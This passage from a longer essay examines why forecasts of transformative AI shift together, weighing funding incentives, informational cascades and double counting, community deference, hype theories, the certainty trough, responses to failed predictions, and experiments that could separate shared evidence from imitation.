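The collapse of a major funder offers another test. In 2022 the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, began giving large sums to people and organisations concerned with the long-term risks of AI. It dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt that November. If grants and jobs had been keeping forecast dates for transformative AI early, the loss of the fund should have made those dates later, but they moved earlier over the following year. This test is weak because other funders remained and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy.

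Researchers also have reason to be cautious, because a failed forecast can damage a whole field's reputation, as speakers at the 1984 panel on the "AI winter" knew. If many researchers privately expect AI soon but think it unwise to say so, a change in what is respectable to say could lead them all to speak at once. Confidence would then appear to surge although nobody had become more confident. The open letters of 2023 may have caused such a change. But respondents to the researcher survey did not have to put their names to a date, so they had much less reason to hide their views in 2022. Their median forecast still moved by 13 years.

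The incentive explanation cannot be tested if every forecast counts in its favour. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of catastrophe promote the industry as much as optimism does, because both make AI seem all-powerful. That may be right, but if optimism and alarm both attract investors, and caution protects reputations, then any forecast can be attributed to self-interest. A fair test would require stating beforehand who gains from which forecast date.

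### Imitation and deference

People can also converge on a forecast by following one another, even if each is rational. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person who has seen what others did does best to follow them, regardless of her own information.

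Suppose people decide one after another whether to bet that AI will arrive soon. At the outset, "soon" and "not soon" are equally likely. Each person has a private clue that is right 60% of the time and can see how earlier people bet, but not their clues. If the evidence is balanced, she tosses a coin.

The first person follows her own clue. If the second person's clue agrees with the first bet, he makes the same bet. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel and he tosses a coin. There are then three possible results after two people:

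- Both bet correctly. Either both clues were right (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%), or only the first was right and the coin favoured the first bet (0.6 × 0.4 × ½ = 12%). The total is 48%.
- Both bet wrongly. Either both clues were wrong (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%), or only the first was wrong and the coin favoured the first bet (0.4 × 0.6 × ½ = 12%). The total is 28%.
- They bet differently, which has the remaining chance of 24%.

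Now suppose both bet on "soon" and the third person's clue points to "not soon". The first bet reveals a clue for "soon", which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The second bet is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. It had an 80% chance if "soon" is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds by 8/7. Together the two bets give odds of 1.71. The third person's own clue divides these by 1.5, leaving 1.14, or a 53% chance that "soon" is right, so she bets on "soon" despite her clue. Everyone after her is in the same position, because she would have bet on "soon" whichever clue she had and her bet therefore adds no information.

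If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first. The probability that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is 0.28/0.76, or about 37%. A person who relied only on her own clue would be wrong 40% of the time, so a thousand people in a cascade do hardly better than one person alone. If 101 people each bet independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

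A cascade is also fragile, so it could produce cycles. Suppose everyone is betting on "soon" when a company publishes a test result that points the other way and is no more reliable than a private clue. The odds from public information fall from 1.71 to 1.14. The next person with a clue for "not soon" will now follow that clue, and a new cascade may start in the opposite direction. Opinion could therefore reverse after minor news, such as one disappointing product.

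Cascades of this kind do occur in laboratories. In *Cascade Effects*, Neill cites an experiment by the economists Anderson and Holt in which volunteers took turns guessing which of two urns a ball had come from. Neill distinguishes these cases, where one answer is objectively right, from reputational cascades, where people agree because agreement itself benefits them.

The simple model fits AI forecasting poorly, however, because forecasters often publish more than a bet. If the first person in the example gives a 60% chance of "soon", the second can say 69% if his clue agrees and 50% if it doesn't. Anyone can then work out what his clue was, so information keeps accumulating. Published reasons help further, because readers can check the arguments. Cascades are therefore less likely on Metaculus, or among people who explain their dates at length, than when people make a simple public choice,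 such as signing an open letter or leaving university for an AI company.

Forecasters who publish probabilities can still count the same evidence several times. Suppose a new test result justifies moving from 50% to 75%, which triples the odds. Two respected forecasters see it and both publish 75%. A third who has seen the same result should also say 75%. If she treats the result and the two forecasts as three independent pieces of evidence, she multiplies the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and says 96%. If later news cancels the result, everyone should return to 50%, which is a drop of 46 percentage points for her and 25 for the others.

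Double counting could therefore turn moderate news into large swings in both directions, even when choices aren't coarse and reasons aren't hidden. The reaction to METR's report in November 2026 fits this explanation fairly well. Anthropic had already published an estimate of its own acceleration. A forecaster who believed that estimate, then reacted fully to METR's and again to other people's reactions, would have counted much the same progress more than once.

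Researchers have described the communities where such imitation might happen, but have seldom measured it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources) and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student may find the subject through a reading group, take career advice from the same circle, and then read its forums while working at an AI company.

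According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, Ahmed and colleagues also noted the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that all its members would come to think alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly warns that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths. These observations make deference plausible, but a description of four areas of activity can't establish that anyone copied a date. That would require records of who saw whose forecast and when they changed their own.

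Other evidence suggests that deference has limits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI specialists argued for months, but their views barely converged. Kokotajlo and Lifland work in the same organisation and use the same model, but in August 2026 their dates for a 90% chance of an automated coder were forty years apart. In the summer of 2022, researchers' median forecast stayed near 2060, although Metaculus users' public forecasts had already moved a long way.

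*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested for imitation by measuring whether the crowd on an elite forecasting platform had drifted towards the forecasts of AI language models. Three major models made very similar errors (average correlation 0.77), so a crowd that relied on them would have picked up a recognisable set of mistakes. The crowd moved no further towards the models' answers than towards the truth. But the test had a statistical power of only 23%, so it would have missed an effect of the target size about three times in four. The models' biases also matched those people showed before ChatGPT existed, probably because the models had learned them from people. Two groups can therefore make the same mistakes without either currently copying the other.

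### Promises that attract money and obligations

In the sociology of expectations, a forecast is also part of a negotiation between researchers and funders. The sociologist Harro van Lente described the sequence in the 1990s. A laboratory promises a result, which brings it money and freedom to work. Funders then turn the promise into specific requirements and judge the laboratory by them. If the results fall short, the researchers must lower the promise, explain the delay or find other funders.

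DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative fits this explanation closely. The agency promised Congress military applications, including a vehicle that could drive itself, and abandoned the vehicle in 1987. The AI Now Institute treats the initiative, which cost about a billion dollars, as a forerunner of the present pursuit of AGI. The similarities include fear of a foreign rival and reliance on more computing power. But DARPA had promised particular machines, so people could tell when they did not work.

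AGI is much vaguer, and Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that this vagueness sustains the excitement about it. He uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation that extend so far into an undefined future that they are "nearly impossible to verify in the present". People disagree about what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will arrive and how it will make money, and each uncertainty lets promoters adjust the promise. AGI can seem close enough to require investment now, but distant enough that nobody can yet say the promise has failed. Venture capital suits such promises because its investors bet on companies that have no profits yet and sometimes encourage founders to overpromise.

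The best support for this account comes from comparing vague promises with narrow ones. Belsunces Gonçalves cites earlier research suggesting that excitement about a technology with broad, undefined uses recovers from disappointment more easily, because promoters can redirect it. Machine translation and expert systems had specific jobs, and confidence in each took many years to recover after they failed. Confidence in AGI recovered within months of the disappointment over GPT-5. Deep hype predicts this quick recovery, but the models also became noticeably more useful that winter, which would have revived confidence in any case.

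Belsunces Gonçalves has weaker evidence about dates. He writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles", and lists forecasts by Legg, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. These forecasts come from different people and concern different events, so they show disagreement more than a shift. He doesn't compare any of the dates with a funding round. Such forecasts can also sometimes be checked. In 2011 Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human has already missed its deadline. Deep hype describes predictions of a singularity in 2045 better than it describes leaders' predictions for next year. It also cannot explain why Metaculus users, who were not selling anything, moved their dates so much closer after 2020.

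The better-known hype cycle, which the consultancy Gartner popularised, has a different weakness, in that an analyst can make almost any history fit it by choosing which technology to plot. Belsunces Gonçalves cites critics who call it a folk theory, inaccurate and too simple to guide decisions. Its curve levels off at the end as people learn what a technology is good for. Expert systems followed the curve rather well, since the excitement collapsed and the technique survived as ordinary business software. But "AI" as a whole has had several peaks, and there is no AGI product whose uses people could learn. The curve also gives no durations, so nobody in October 2025 could have used it to predict whether disillusionment would last three months or thirty years.

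Galanos suggests that hype moves from one social group to another rather than simply rising and falling. This fits several episodes better than a single curve does. In the mid-1970s, the elite American laboratories were losing funding while the field's main interest group nearly tripled its membership. In early 2022, newspapers were disillusioned with AI while Metaculus users were becoming more confident. Two historians could reasonably date the same boom differently if they followed different groups.

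### Distance from the work

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed a related pattern when he studied nuclear missile guidance systems. The engineers who designed and tested the systems knew their weaknesses and were fairly uncertain about their accuracy. Managers, military users and others who supported the programme but did not do the technical work were much more certain. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons were highly uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because uncertainty, plotted against distance from the technical work, is high at both ends and low in the middle.

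If the pattern holds in AI, builders should have more doubts than the executives, investors and enthusiasts who depend on them. Bar-Hillel and Oettinger lost faith in machine translation years before the government agencies stopped funding it. In the 1980s, some researchers gave warnings while companies were still buying AI systems. In October 2025, Karpathy, who had worked on the models, thought the industry was overpredicting.

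There are at least as many exceptions. Simon and Newell wrote some of the first AI programs and made some of the boldest forecasts. Hinton became more alarmed because of what he knew about neural networks. AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, who were further from the goal. The public, even further away, expected several kinds of advanced AI within five years.

The theory is hard to test on AGI forecasts partly because a missile exists and has a test record, while nobody has built AGI, so nobody has an insider's knowledge of it. A researcher who improves one type of algorithm may know its faults well but have no special insight into when machines will do every job. The theory is also about people's degree of certainty, and most records of AI forecasts contain only a median. An engineer and an investor could both give a median of 2032, even if the engineer's range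 spans thirty years and the investor's only four. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to ask people in each position for the dates by which they give AGI a 10% and a 90% chance, then compare the gaps between those dates.

### After a date has passed

Forecasters might also fail to learn because they cannot admit a mistake. The classic source for this idea is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin of Chicago, who said aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. According to the book, the group had made little effort to win converts before that date, but when no flood came, the members became more convinced than ever and began to seek publicity. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, the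 discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with events.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compares the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed. Martin's group had sought converts for months before the predicted flood. Her follower Charles Laughead had published her message in a magazine and announced a book. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken, one of the researchers, wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". After the date passed, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved.

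Riecken had also influenced the events he was observing. The members believed he had special spiritual importance, and he encouraged this belief. On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then asked Laughead for help with his doubts, and Laughead replied with the speech about faith that Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. When Riecken came back and declared that his doubts were gone, Martin wrote the new message, explaining that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light.

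Later studies mostly failed to find the effect. Kelly cites research on a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions either did not increase recruitment or reduced it. Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) argued that groups usually survive failed predictions. Kelly replies that surviving groups are much easier to find and study. He says that of Melton's five examples of survival, two fell apart at once, one lost many of its members and the fate of another cannot be verified. Kelly's findings badly damage the original case, but they do not refute cognitive dissonance in general, which has a large experimental literature of its own.

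AI forecasters have mostly behaved like the groups in the later studies. After their dates failed or began to look doubtful, Good postponed his, McCarthy widened his range to 500 years and Schank admitted he had been wrong. *AI 2027* moved its forecasts to later dates before 2027 arrived. Kurzweil comes closest to the classic pattern, because he rated his own predictions for 2009 much more favourably than independent volunteers did. But even he only kept his date, and the failure of earlier predictions did not make him more confident.

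Kelly's point about survivors applies to this record too. A researcher who predicted human-level AI by 1975, was embarrassed and moved into database software would probably never have published another forecast. Anyone who studies people with several published forecasts will therefore overestimate how often forecasters persist after a failure.

Many forecasters give up a date but keep the belief that human-level AI will come. This may be the right response, even though it can look like stubbornness. If human-level AI has an unknown but constant yearly chance of arriving, ten years without it are good evidence against a forecast of five years but very weak evidence that it will never arrive.

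### Shared evidence or shared opinion

The rival explanation is that forecasts moved together because forecasters learned the same things at the same time. It has strong support from 2022 to 2024, when groups with little connection to one another all moved their forecasts earlier as the models improved. Forecasters who answered after OpenAI announced o3's score on FrontierMath came much closer to the eventual result than those who answered before. People who were only copying one another would have had no particular reason to become more accurate.

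The explanation works less well for late 2025, when many forecasters moved their dates later by more than the passage of time required, even though the main measures of AI ability kept rising. Mostly, the arguments about whether the trend could last had changed, and these reached people through a few widely followed podcasts and blogs. A listener who finds Patel's argument about continual learning convincing is weighing a reason rather than copying his date. Still, a hundred listeners convinced by the same interview have not made a hundred independent judgements, because any error in the argument affects them all.

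Dates alone can't distinguish these explanations, because two forecasters who both shorten their timelines by two years in February could have read the same report or each other's forecasts. The table lists comparisons that would help tell the explanations apart.

| Whom or what to observe | If forecasters respond to evidence | If forecasters copy one another |
|---|---|---|
| People who see a new result but no forecasts | They move | They hardly move |
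| People who see new forecasts but no new result | They hardly move | They move |
| Groups that seldom read each other | They move at about the same time | One moves later, or not at all |
| A famous forecast based on an error | People who check it ignore it | Many follow it until someone corrects it |

LEAP questions the same panel repeatedly, so it could make the first two comparisons by experiment. It could show a random quarter of its members a new test result, another quarter their colleagues' median forecast, another quarter both, and the rest neither. The group that saw both would show whether panelists count the same evidence twice. If a panelist already knows the test result and knows that her colleagues had no other evidence, their forecasts should hardly move her further.

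Errors are useful for testing social explanations because their influence on other forecasts can be traced. In January 2026, a newspaper mistakenly reported that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034. His forecast had changed much less than that, so anyone who moved their own forecast later because of the story was responding to an exaggerated change. Metaculus' full records might show a jump in the days after the story, but the readings quoted earlier are too far apart to show one, with weeks between them.

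Even clear evidence that forecasters follow one another would not show that they imitate blindly. METR saw internal data at Anthropic that outsiders could not, so it was reasonable for outsiders to change their forecasts when METR published its conclusion. To distinguish this kind of change from blind imitation, researchers would need to know what each forecaster had already seen. A forecasting platform could collect that information by asking users, each time they change a date, which new result or argument prompted the change and whose forecasts they had read that week.
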